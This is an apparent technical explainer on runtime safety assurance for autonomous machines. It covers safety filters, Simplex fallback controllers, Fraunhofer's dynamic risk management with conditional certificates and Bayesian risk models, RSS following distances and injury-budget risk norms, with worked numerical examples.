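The left side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term is the change that would happen anyway, and the second is the effect of the command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. In its simplest form, the filter takes the command u_nom that the controller wants and solves

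minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the condition above and the limits of the motors and brakes.

For the warehouse robot, h is the spare distance d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the shelf. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(h/v − 1), where u is the acceleration. At 4 m/s and 12 m from the shelf, the robot may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same speed, it can at most hold its speed at 8 m, must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 6 m, and must brake at the full certified 2 m/s² at 4 m. The filter therefore replaces one abrupt takeover at 4 m with gradual braking that starts at 8 m. A steeper α delays the braking, so with α(h) = 4h the robot can hold its speed until it is 5 m away.

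The calculation is quick for machines that fit the equation above. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the simplest version, without motor limits, can be solved with an explicit formula. Jäger and colleagues point out that for other machines the optimisation is much harder and its worst-case running time is difficult to bound. Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine with limited motors is also an open problem.

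Hobbs and colleagues count smooth corrections among the advantages of safety filters, while Jäger and colleagues warn of chattering, in which small fluctuations near the boundary switch the constraint on and off and wear out the motors. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to noisy measurements. Filters can also prevent a machine from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have. For example, a robot might stop safely behind an obstacle and never reach its destination.

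A blending system mixes the two controllers' commands. It adds (1 − σ) times the high-performance command to σ times the high-assurance one, where the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches danger. This avoids abrupt switches and takes little computing time, but safety is hard to prove. For example, if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. To rule out such cases, designers may have to bring in the high-assurance controller earlier than necessary, which loses some performance.

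**Online reachability.** The machine can also calculate, in every cycle, all the states that it might reach in the next few seconds. This avoids much of the conservatism, because the calculation covers only the current situation, but it takes computing time. The true set of reachable states usually has a curved shape. At every time step, the software encloses this set in a simpler shape that is slightly too large, so the errors accumulate. More accurate shapes take longer to compute, and the calculation must finish within the control cycle.

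A version that needs less computation simulates only the fallback manoeuvre and checks that it ends in a state known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues mention standstill for a ground vehicle and a holding circle for an aeroplane. If the surroundings change, engineers only have to update the simulation. However, the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

**Precomputed regions.** Engineers can instead calculate the region of attraction before the machine goes into service, so the decision module only has to look up whether a state is inside it, which is very fast. Most of the effort goes into the proof, which can become impractical for machines with many state variables. The region also has to cover every condition the machine might meet, which makes it conservative. Jäger and colleagues try to reduce this conservatism while keeping the fast lookup.

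### Two fallback controllers on a delivery robot

Their robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of it. The condition that varies is how sharply the path bends. The team divided the possible bends into narrow bands and, for each band, calculated the states from which a fallback controller can return the robot to the path without exceeding the 1 m limit.

The team first proved that the controller always converges from within a small ellipse around the path. A program then took a box of other states and calculated a tube containing every route the robot could follow from it. If the tube stayed within the limit and ended in the ellipse, the program accepted the box as safe. Otherwise it split the box into smaller ones and tried again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one version of the fallback controller, or roughly 40 hours for the 24 versions they compared.

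While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which bands the robot could meet during a recovery and accepts only states that are safe in all of them. On a gently curving path, it can accept a larger region of states than if they had to be safe for every bend. The estimate of the bend is now part of the safety function. Fitting a curve to many points along the path may underestimate a sharp corner, but with only a few points, noise causes false alarms.

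The team also used two fallback controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The module allows a command if either controller could recover from the resulting state, and it can switch between them during a recovery.

To measure the gain in operating range, the team ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never went more than 1 m from the path. When the core took over, the robot was on average 0.439 m from the path with both fallback controllers, compared with 0.406 m with only the slower one and 0.392 m with only the faster one. Having both therefore gave the main controller 8 to 12 percent more room. This modest gain reflects only the addition of a second fallback controller. The team also proved that adjusting the region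 to the path can only enlarge it, but did not measure how much this delays takeovers.

The simulation used the same equations as the proof. Those equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays, and the physical robot behaved very differently. The team drove it around circles of three sizes, injected steering faults, and varied how far ahead the decision module predicted the robot's state. The table shows the robot's greatest distance from the path on any of the circles.

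| Prediction | Slower fallback only | Faster fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was always enough in the idealised simulation, but on the physical robot it allowed errors of more than 9 m. Only a 0.75-second prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every arrangement. At 0.5 seconds, each fallback controller was safe alone, but using both together was not, because the module sometimes switched to the faster one during a recovery and the robot then drifted too far.

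The proof therefore does not cover the physical robot, whose safety depends on a margin that the team chose by experiment. This margin makes the core take over earlier. With a margin of 0.75 seconds, the robot used at most 0.68 m of its permitted 1 m, so the margin probably took away more room than the second fallback controller added. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the proof so that engineers would not have to tune the margin by trial.

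The module needed little computing time. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, about 8 percent of the 50 ms cycle. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and it is only the slowest the team observed, whereas a certifier would want a proven upper bound. The robot also had a desktop-class Intel processor. The team says that a formal timing analysis is still necessary.

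Finally, they trained a neural network on recordings of a person steering the robot and let it drive. In three runs on an urban track, the core intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but the network was in control almost all the time, which is the goal of Simplex.

### Extending the core to perception and missions

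Even a core that can always recover the machine must detect an obstacle to avoid it. Perception Simplex, an earlier extension of the architecture, adds a simple obstacle detector to the core. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and its designers can prove that it detects any object above a certain height at a given distance. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the car's neural network misses an obstacle, the core stops the car. But the core cannot locate the lanes, so it also brakes for objects beside the road.

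In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), let the core use the lane markings that the neural network detects, a kind of dependence on unverified software that safety standards normally prohibit. With the markings, the core brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. The team tested the design in a driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that the network failed to report. They ran each arrangement ten times.

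| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: completed routes | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Bansal and colleagues prove that the core is as safe as before against missed obstacles if the lane markings are correct. They argue that relying on this assumption adds no risk, because a car with wrong lane markings is already dangerous, just as a car with broken brakes is. They allow the core to use an output only if it is independent of obstacle detection, meaning neither function feeds into the other.

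This definition does not exclude a common cause. The lane markings and obstacle reports both come from one neural network processing the same images, so glare could corrupt both at once. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the car is then at greater risk than with Perception Simplex, though no worse off than with the network alone, and their guarantee does not cover this case. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it suits a motorway with separated traffic better than a city street.

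The same team also tried sending information in the other direction. Before it brakes, the core sends the obstacle's location to the planning software and lets it look for another route. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, where the core would otherwise have stopped it. This adds little risk because the core checks the new plan and still brakes if it is unsafe.

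In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose combining Simplex with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and some newer robots. The foundation models would help a machine interpret its surroundings and plan, but would not control it directly. A Simplex layer with a verified controller would guard the machine during operation. This is a research agenda, and they have not tested the complete system.

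A command can be safe and still cause a car to fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose planning software skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or took routes that used too much fuel. An ordinary Simplex system detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44 percent of their missions, the same as with no protection. When they added a check that predicts whether the car can still complete its mission, the figure rose to 73 percent. The check relies on data about the checkpoints, the restricted areas and the remaining fuel, all of which an assessor would have to review if the check were part of the safety core. Since missing a checkpoint usually endangers no one, a designer could keep the check outside the core and avoid most of that work.

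## The case for assessing risk while the system runs

The Simplex core on a warehouse robot assumes braking of 2 m/s² even when the brakes can achieve 4. Engineers at two Fraunhofer research institutes in Germany want the robot to determine which figure currently applies and set its limits to match, an approach they call dynamic risk management. Trapp, Schneider and Gereon Weiss presented an early version in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018), and Schneider, Rasmus Adler, Jan Reich and others have developed it since.

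Risk depends on context. Designers have to allow for every situation a machine might be in, but if its software can identify the current situation while it runs, the machine can use the limit that is safe there. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) adds that conventional methods would require such strict worst-case assumptions that nobody could develop autonomous machines at a reasonable price.

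Another motive for assessing risk while the system runs is that automated cars can drive too cautiously. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) cites pilot studies by German carmakers in which passengers found the cars slow and hesitant. Adler blames safety calculations that consider only how objects could physically move. These calculations also work poorly when there are several hazards at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right.

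In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) at Fraunhofer propose planning for the worst case in the current situation instead of the worst case across all possible situations. A car on a dry road would still assume that the vehicle ahead might brake hard, but it would stop assuming snow. Adler, also at Fraunhofer, goes further and wants vehicles to assess risk without calculating the worst case at all. The first approach needs reliable measurements of present conditions, and Adler's also needs probabilities for what other people will do next.

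### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Trapp divides an adaptive machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes the first one's settings. In Fraunhofer's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) he warns against the usual practice of scattering if-then rules through the code, because nobody can then tell which configurations are possible. The managing system runs a loop of four steps. On the warehouse robot, they might work as follows:

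1. Monitor: sensors record the load, the state of the floor, the deceleration in recent stops and the positions of people.
2. Analyse: the software estimates what the robot can do and how dangerous the situation is.
3. Plan: it looks for settings that are safe under those estimates and picks the most productive.
4. Execute: it applies the settings, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the robot has 2 m of clear floor ahead. At its certified braking rate of 2 m/s², it may travel at up to 2.8 m/s. If its recent stops support an estimate of 3.5 m/s², after a margin for error, the planner can allow 3.7 m/s. If somebody then loads a heavy pallet and the estimate drops to 2.5 m/s², the limit falls to 3.2 m/s.

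The four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. In dynamic risk management this store contains safety models at runtime, which are hazard analyses, safety concepts and similar documents in a form that software can evaluate. Trapp wants the machine to assess its safety by the same principles as a safety engineer, partly so that people can trace how it reached its conclusions.

Schneider and colleagues split the analysis step into two assessments. Dynamic capability assessment determines what the machine can currently guarantee, given its wear, its faults, the weather and the information it receives from other machines. Dynamic risk assessment determines how much harm a fault or a planned action could cause in the present situation. It repeats part of the hazard analysis during operation and so determines what the machine must be able to guarantee. The planner then has to keep these required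 guarantees within what the machine can provide.

In Trapp's cruise-control example, unintended acceleration rates ASIL C in the city and ASIL B on the highway. If a car loses a backup component and can support only ASIL B, a conventional design would switch cruise control off everywhere. On the Fraunhofer reasoning, the car could keep cruise control on until it leaves the highway. The planner can also lower the risk, for instance by slowing the car so that any collision would be less severe.

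In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) apply a similar loop to a drone. Their software generates a tree of the component failures and cyberattacks that could make the drone hit someone. An attacker might, for example, flood the control computer with messages until flight commands get lost. The loop calculates the probability of each hazard from the tree and passes it to the planner, which can end the mission and fly the drone home. The tree describes the drone's components and connections but not its state, so the group lets the loop change only the components and the data flow between them.

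### The distance to the car in front

The gap a car keeps from the vehicle ahead shows how much a better estimate can help. The best-known formal rule for this gap comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the model.

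RSS requires that a car never cause an accident, as long as other road users behave within reasonable bounds. These bounds are a judgement about how people can be expected to behave on the road, and need not be physical limits. RSS does not require absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it and could avoid this danger only by staying parked.

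For the following distance, the model assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at a rate b_lead. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at b_own until it stops. If both vehicles start at speed v, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v²/(2b_lead).

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

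Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s². The table gives the gap for different braking assumptions.

| Assumption | b_own | b_lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own brakes or road may be poor | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Own braking known to be good | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Snow, own figure lowered | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 95.5 m |
| Snow, both figures lowered | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 20.5 m |

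With information that its own brakes are good, the car can shorten the gap by 27.6 m. If every car is 5 m long and does the same, a lane carries about 4,040 cars an hour instead of 1,590. On snow, the car has to lengthen the gap. Most of the lost capacity could be recovered by assuming that the vehicle ahead will also brake weakly, but the assumption could be wrong, because that vehicle may have better tyres or reach a cleared stretch of road first.

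If the car keeps the 12.8 m gap because it overestimates its braking, but can brake at only 4 m/s², then under the formula's assumptions it hits the braking vehicle about two seconds later at a relative speed of 10.8 m/s (39 km/h).

Changing the parameters can also invalidate the formula's proof, which assumes that the following car brakes less hard than the one in front. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sidorenko and colleagues on the case where the following car brakes harder. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at only 4, the formula gives a gap of zero. But the following car closes the gap by 0.75 m during its response time and by another 1.1 m before it slows to the same speed, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 m. Designers who fix both braking rates can check once that the proof applies, but software that updates the rates needs a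 formula that covers both cases.

### Does RSS hold up traffic?

Trapp compares RSS to the light barrier on a factory machine and considers both too inflexible, because the assumed deceleration should differ between dry roads, heavy rain and snow. This is a little unfair to RSS, since the required gap already varies with speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. However, they expect regulation to set the values, whereas Schneider and colleagues want a separate software layer to adjust them continuously. Schneider and colleagues also note that human drivers often break the RSS rules in normal traffic, so a car that always obeys them may drive too cautiously without necessarily being safer.

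In *Vision Zero*, the Mobileye engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) also want to keep traffic flowing. They object to cutting urban speed limits from 50 to 30 km/h because journeys would take about two-thirds longer. They propose instead that cars brake gently as soon as the gap to the car ahead becomes unsafe. Existing emergency braking activates only when a collision is at most about two seconds away at current speeds. A car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s could therefore get within 2 cm of it before the system reacted. They estimate that their alternative would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, assuming sensors and brakes fail in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

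Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) also report that RSS reduces traffic efficiency, because it produces long following distances. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests a less conservative version in 6,146 car-following episodes recorded from drivers in Shanghai, including 223 near crashes. The original formula assumes that the following car accelerates as hard as possible during its response time. The modified version uses the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if it was positive, and adds a small gap for standstill.

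With this change, simulated cars drove faster on average and kept shorter gaps than with the original RSS. They were also safer than the human drivers. In most of the near crashes, the shortest time to collision rose on average from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one type of controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 with another. The change also made the cars' acceleration less stable, so the researchers had to modify both controllers.

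These results support the modest form of dynamic risk management, in which a measured value replaces a worst-case one. They concern one car following another, so they do not show how many more cars a road could carry. Setting the acceleration term to zero in the example above also shortens the 40.4 m gap by only 5.4 m, much less than knowing the state of the brakes would. A car can easily measure its own acceleration, but it cannot fully test its brakes without braking hard.

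Measurements can also show that a fixed limit is too loose. The standard RSS parameters are valid only if the brakes work, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a car that loses braking power may appear safe when it is not. Their software estimates how soon a protective mechanism in the car will restrict the brakes, and it increases the gap before that happens. They prove that the extended rules preserve the RSS guarantees and report that the checks use less than 1 percent of the computer's capacity.

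### Certificates with conditions

A car can monitor its own brakes, but machines that work together also depend on equipment from other manufacturers. A baler, for example, picks up rows of cut grass or straw and presses them into bales while a tractor pulls it. Modern balers can control the tractor's speed and steering, sometimes using a third company's sensor to locate the rows. The baler's manufacturer knows from industry guidelines how to send commands to any compatible tractor, but not how reliably a particular tractor will carry them out.

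The Fraunhofer engineers handle this problem with conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. A ConSert lists several guarantees that a machine can give and the conditions for each. The conditions are either demands that other machines have to meet or runtime evidence from the machine's own monitors. Safety experts or an independent body check the whole certificate before the machine goes on sale, as they would an ordinary certificate. During operation, the software only has to check which conditions are met.

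Schneider and colleagues explain how this works for the baler. The agricultural manufacturers agree that whoever makes the controlling application is responsible for the whole combination, which here is the baler's manufacturer. Its engineers analyse the hazards, such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it should not. They deal with possible causes in the baler by conventional methods, and for possible causes in the tractor or the sensor they write a demand into the baler's ConSert.

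When a farmer connects the machines, the software evaluates the certificates from the bottom up. The tractor and the sensor first determine which of their guarantees currently hold and pass these to the baler. The baler compares them with its demands, determines its own guarantee and sets a speed limit.

Suppose a tractor guarantees to stop any unintended acceleration within 0.2 seconds if its two speed sensors agree, and within 0.5 seconds if only one works. If the baler's engineers decide that the tractor may travel about 0.8 m before the fault ends, the baler can allow 15 km/h in the first case and 6 km/h in the second. If neither guarantee holds, the driver has to take over. Without certificates, the manufacturer would have to limit every tractor to 6 km/h, or less if some models react more slowly.

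ConSerts partly address the argument that every mode multiplies the checking. A tractor may have 59,049 internal configurations, but if it can give only three guarantees, the baler's engineers have only three cases to consider. The tractor's engineers still have to show that each configuration leads to the correct guarantee. The method also depends on the demands covering every way one machine can endanger the other. Schneider and colleagues stress that a combination of safe machines is not automatically safe, so they make one manufacturer responsible for the whole.

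### Two trucks in a platoon

Reich and colleagues worked through a complete set of ConSerts for two trucks driving close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the one behind. The engineers use the RSS formula to define a safe distance and rate the hazard of following any closer as ASIL D.

Designers can assume the worst case for each quantity in the formula or measure its value during operation. They must justify an assumption with physics, such as the assumption that the leading truck never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s². If they measure a value instead, they must build the monitor to the integrity level of the hazard it guards against, here ASIL D. For the platoon, the designers chose to measure both trucks' speeds and the delay on the radio link. The following truck evaluates the combined result because only it can bring the platoon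 to a safe state if the link fails.

| Condition | Accuracy of leader's reported speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed and engine-based measurements both work | within 2 km/h | small gap |
| Only the engine-based measurement works | within 4 km/h | medium gap |
| Engine-based measurement fails | no guarantee | no platooning |

The first two rows also require a radio delay below 300 milliseconds and a reliable measurement of the follower's own speed. If the leader's stability control system fails and the wheel-speed measurement is lost, the trucks move further apart but can continue as a platoon. A simpler design would have to end the platoon.

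Under the RSS formula, if the leader brakes at 9.81 m/s² from 80 km/h, an error of 2 km/h in its reported speed changes its braking distance by 1.2 m, and an error of 4 km/h changes it by 2.5 m. The failed sensor therefore adds little more than a metre to the gap. A delay of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 6.7 m, so a better radio link would shorten the gap more than a better speed sensor. Reich and colleagues show how to engineer the certificates but do not measure how much fuel they would save.

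*Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems* (Müller, 2019) applied similar contracts to simulated vehicle platoons. When no safe form of cooperation is available, the software uses the remaining guarantees to decide how far to reduce the vehicles' functions.

### Predicting what people will do

ConSerts mainly describe what machines can do. To cover the behaviour of people and other vehicles, Reich and Trapp introduced the SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) framework in 2020. An earlier risk model from their group used general measures of controllability and severity and ignored road layout, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users. SINADRA accounts for these with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

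Many risk monitors react to movement, so they register danger only once the vehicle ahead slows down. A Bayesian network can include the causes of braking. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in 2 percent of all three-second periods. Children are standing at the kerb in half of the periods with hard braking and in 5 percent of the others. If the car detects children, the probability of hard braking is

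(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17 percent.

If it detects none, the probability is about 1 percent. The car can therefore increase its distance before the brake lights ahead come on, and keep a shorter one when there are no warning signs. Reich and Wellstein published software that does this in four steps. It classifies the situation, estimates what the other driver intends, generates a range of possible movements and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it on a braking vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator.

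Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. In *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023), SINADRA classifies the likely behaviour of another vehicle, and a controller uses the result to keep the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen level. An emergency braking system takes over if a violation occurs anyway. The combined system drove less conservatively without more safety violations.

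Fraunhofer and the Japanese company Hitachi have also applied the method to warehouses. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022) explains that existing systems either keep robots and workers apart or stop a robot whenever its path crosses a worst-case area around a worker. Fraunhofer IESE predicts that, with ConSerts and SINADRA, robots will spend 20 percent less time moving in places where people travel in a similar direction. Adler said in 2023 that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts, but that the version for complex traffic still needed work.

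*ReSonAte* (2021) describes a system that estimates risk using diagrams of how threats lead to accidents and which safeguards could stop them. During operation, it updates the probabilities according to the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. In tests in the CARLA driving simulator, the estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred.

A strong correlation is encouraging but does not show that the probabilities are correct. If the software always estimated one-tenth of the true risk, the correlation would be perfect, but a car that relied on the estimates would accept ten times the intended risk. The researchers also measured the underlying probabilities in simulation, so real traffic could differ. They list confidence bounds on the estimates as future work.

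*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) takes a related approach and calculates a confidence score. The paper describes a Bayesian network connected to a simulated car that drove through changing weather. The network used the weather, road type and the car's speed to estimate how far the safety argument still held.

### Three levels of adaptation

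Trapp thinks the name "dynamic risk assessment" overstates what the method does. In the Fraunhofer essay on adaptive safety control, he sorts adaptive machines into three levels by how much of the safety engineer's work they take over.

At the architecture level, the machine switches components or changes their parameters under conditions that engineers have specified, but the hazard analysis and safety concept don't change. A car adapts at this level when it replaces a disturbed sensor with a software estimate or uses a different braking figure in the rain. Trapp considers this kind of adaptation comparatively easy to build and already very useful.

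At the requirements level, the machine also changes what its safety functions have to achieve. Trapp's example is a small driverless bus in a crowded pedestrian area. Above 5 km/h, it stops whenever someone comes too close. If it followed this rule when stopped in a crowd, it could never set off again. It therefore switches to a different safety concept, in which it monitors whether pedestrians are paying attention, moves slowly into gaps and checks that people make way. The two concepts need different sensors and software, so the machine has to select its requirements before it can find a configuration that meets them.

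At the risk level, the machine would decide how much risk is acceptable. Trapp knows of no existing system that does this and thinks none should. A car may calculate a collision probability or tighten its acceleration limit in the city, but he argues that engineers still do the reasoning about risk, because they wrote the formula and judged the result safe enough.

This applies to SINADRA too, although Reich and Trapp describe it as imitating human risk reasoning. The network may estimate a 17 percent chance of hard braking, but someone has to decide in advance which probability justifies a longer gap.

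In Fraunhofer's *The Complexity Challenge* (2022), Trapp also compares planning adaptations in advance with analysing them during operation. He says that engineers who plan every adaptation can verify all the configurations before release, but may have to simplify the surroundings so much that the machine loses much of its usefulness. Software that analyses the situation during operation has to find only one safe configuration at a time and can use measured values. Even then, Trapp would normally restrict it to modes and parameters that engineers have defined. Analysis during operation leaves fewer cases to analyse in advance, but the software becomes part of the safety argument, and engineers have to show that it will choose correctly in situations they never examined.

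### What the engineers concede

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits require additional engineering to write the certificates, build the monitors and define the risk models, though tools can automate part of the work. Manufacturers also need common data formats and protocols to exchange guarantees. Without them, a machine has too little information about its neighbours and has to return to worst-case assumptions.

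ConSerts cover only variants that the engineers foresaw. If a baler's certificate has no entry for a tractor with a new kind of steering fault, the software cannot create one. Models based on general concepts are somewhat more flexible. Trapp points out that a car does not need to recognise a camel to determine that it cannot drive through a solid body. When its concepts do not cover a situation, the machine has to fall back on a safe reaction, possibly an emergency stop, and report the case to its engineers so that they can extend the model. This is a reasonable plan for a warehouse robot but less useful for an aircraft in flight.

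Perception is a further difficulty because neural networks that recognise people and objects make errors that are hard to predict. The Fraunhofer engineers therefore want to estimate the uncertainty of each output and widen safety margins when it is high. Schneider and colleagues admit that the uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too frequently, though combining estimates from several moments can help. They still see no way to obtain strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended, and would make other, redundant parts of the system responsible for safety.

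They are more confident about capability assessment than about risk assessment. ConSerts use simple true-or-false logic, so engineers can build them to a high integrity level with familiar methods. They call it an open research question whether any safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore suggest placing such models in outer layers, with a conventional safety function as the last layer of defence. Ideally, the outer layers would work well enough that this function rarely had to act.

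This arrangement limits how much efficiency a learned risk model can recover. Suppose the last layer stops a robot whenever a person is within 2 m. If the risk model predicts that the person is about to walk away, the robot can approach to 2 m without slowing down early, but it still cannot pass at 1.5 m. To reduce the 2 m limit, engineers have to give the last layer better information that meets that layer's integrity level. A ConSert for the brakes could provide this, but a learned prediction of where the person will walk cannot yet.

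## The case for risk budgets instead of worst cases

Dynamic risk management gives a machine a different limit in each situation, but each limit still has to make its own situation safe. Supporters of risk budgets argue that engineers should instead cap the total number of people the machines hurt, because that total is what matters, and let designers choose how to stay below the cap. A designer could then accept slightly more risk where caution takes a lot of time or money, and make up for it where caution takes little of either.

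### An injury budget for driverless cars

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), from the Swedish research institute RISE and several vehicle companies, propose risk budgets for automated driving. They want to replace the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, which rates every combination of a hazard and a situation. For a driverless car, the list of situations is practically endless, and the car's own decisions affect which ones it meets.

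Suppose a fault limits the brakes to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. In an ordinary car this is a hazard, because the driver expects the car to brake harder. A driverless car that has detected the fault can slow down and keep a longer gap. If it also avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s². A conventional analysis also assigns one frequency to snow, or to pedestrians running across the road, for all places and seasons. Warg and colleagues think this can make the design too conservative.

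Their alternative starts with consequence classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. The classes can also include events that hurt nobody, such as dented bodywork or a scare that makes a cyclist swerve. Each class has a maximum frequency. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and estimate how often each type leads to each consequence. For every class j, the frequencies must satisfy

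f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j),

where f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k cause consequences of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

Suppose the limit for severe injuries is 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. Incident A happens 10⁻⁶ times per hour and causes a severe injury in 5 percent of cases, so it uses 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget. Incident B happens 4 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour but always causes a severe injury, so it uses 4 × 10⁻⁸. Together they use 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit. If the designers assumed the worst outcome for every incident, they would have to make A about 17 times rarer. A risk budget also lets them trade one incident against the other. If they halve the frequency of B, they can let A happen almost 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, perhaps by driving a little faster where only A can occur.

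Each incident type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, Warg and colleagues suggest one goal for impacts below 10 km/h and another for impacts between 10 and 70 km/h. A third goal covers near misses, in which the car comes within 1 m of someone at more than 10 km/h. In their hypothetical figures, 70 percent of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent moderate ones, so reducing slow collisions frees some of the budget in both injury classes.

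The budget covers every cause of an incident, including programming errors, broken parts and sensors with too little range. This closes a gap in ISO 26262, which lets thousands of software components inherit an ASIL A rating from one safety goal but does not account for their combined failure rate. If each of 1,000 components caused a dangerous failure once in 10⁸ hours, the car would have one every 10⁵ hours.

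A risk budget does not specify how a car should drive. Warg and colleagues expect cars to need some awareness of current risk to stay within the budget, but they criticize earlier proposals for dynamic risk analysis for never defining what a safe system is. They similarly criticize RSS, Mobileye's rule for safe distances, for considering neither how often accidents happen nor how severe they are. They think such methods can help designers meet the budget but cannot replace it.

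### The price of robustness

Worst-case design is inefficient partly because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let a planner choose how many problems to assume will occur together.

They consider plans that must satisfy a constraint such as a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. The planner chooses the x values without knowing the a values exactly. Each aⱼ has an expected value āⱼ and may differ from it by up to âⱼ. A worst-case planner sets every aⱼ to its most harmful value. Bertsimas and Sim introduce a parameter Γ, the number of uncertain quantities that may take their worst values together. The constraint becomes

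ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest âⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

With Γ = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, and with Γ = n the planner is back at the worst case. In between, the plan is certain to hold if no more than Γ quantities change. If more of them change, it will probably still hold, because some will turn out better than expected. When the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

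e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

Their numerical example is a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable load within a weight limit. The 200 items weigh 20 to 29 units each, the limit is 4,000 units, and each weight may be wrong by 10 percent.

| Γ | Chance that the load is too heavy | Value of the load | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | none |
| 36.8 | at most 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
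| 82 | at most 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | none | 5,283 | 5.5% |

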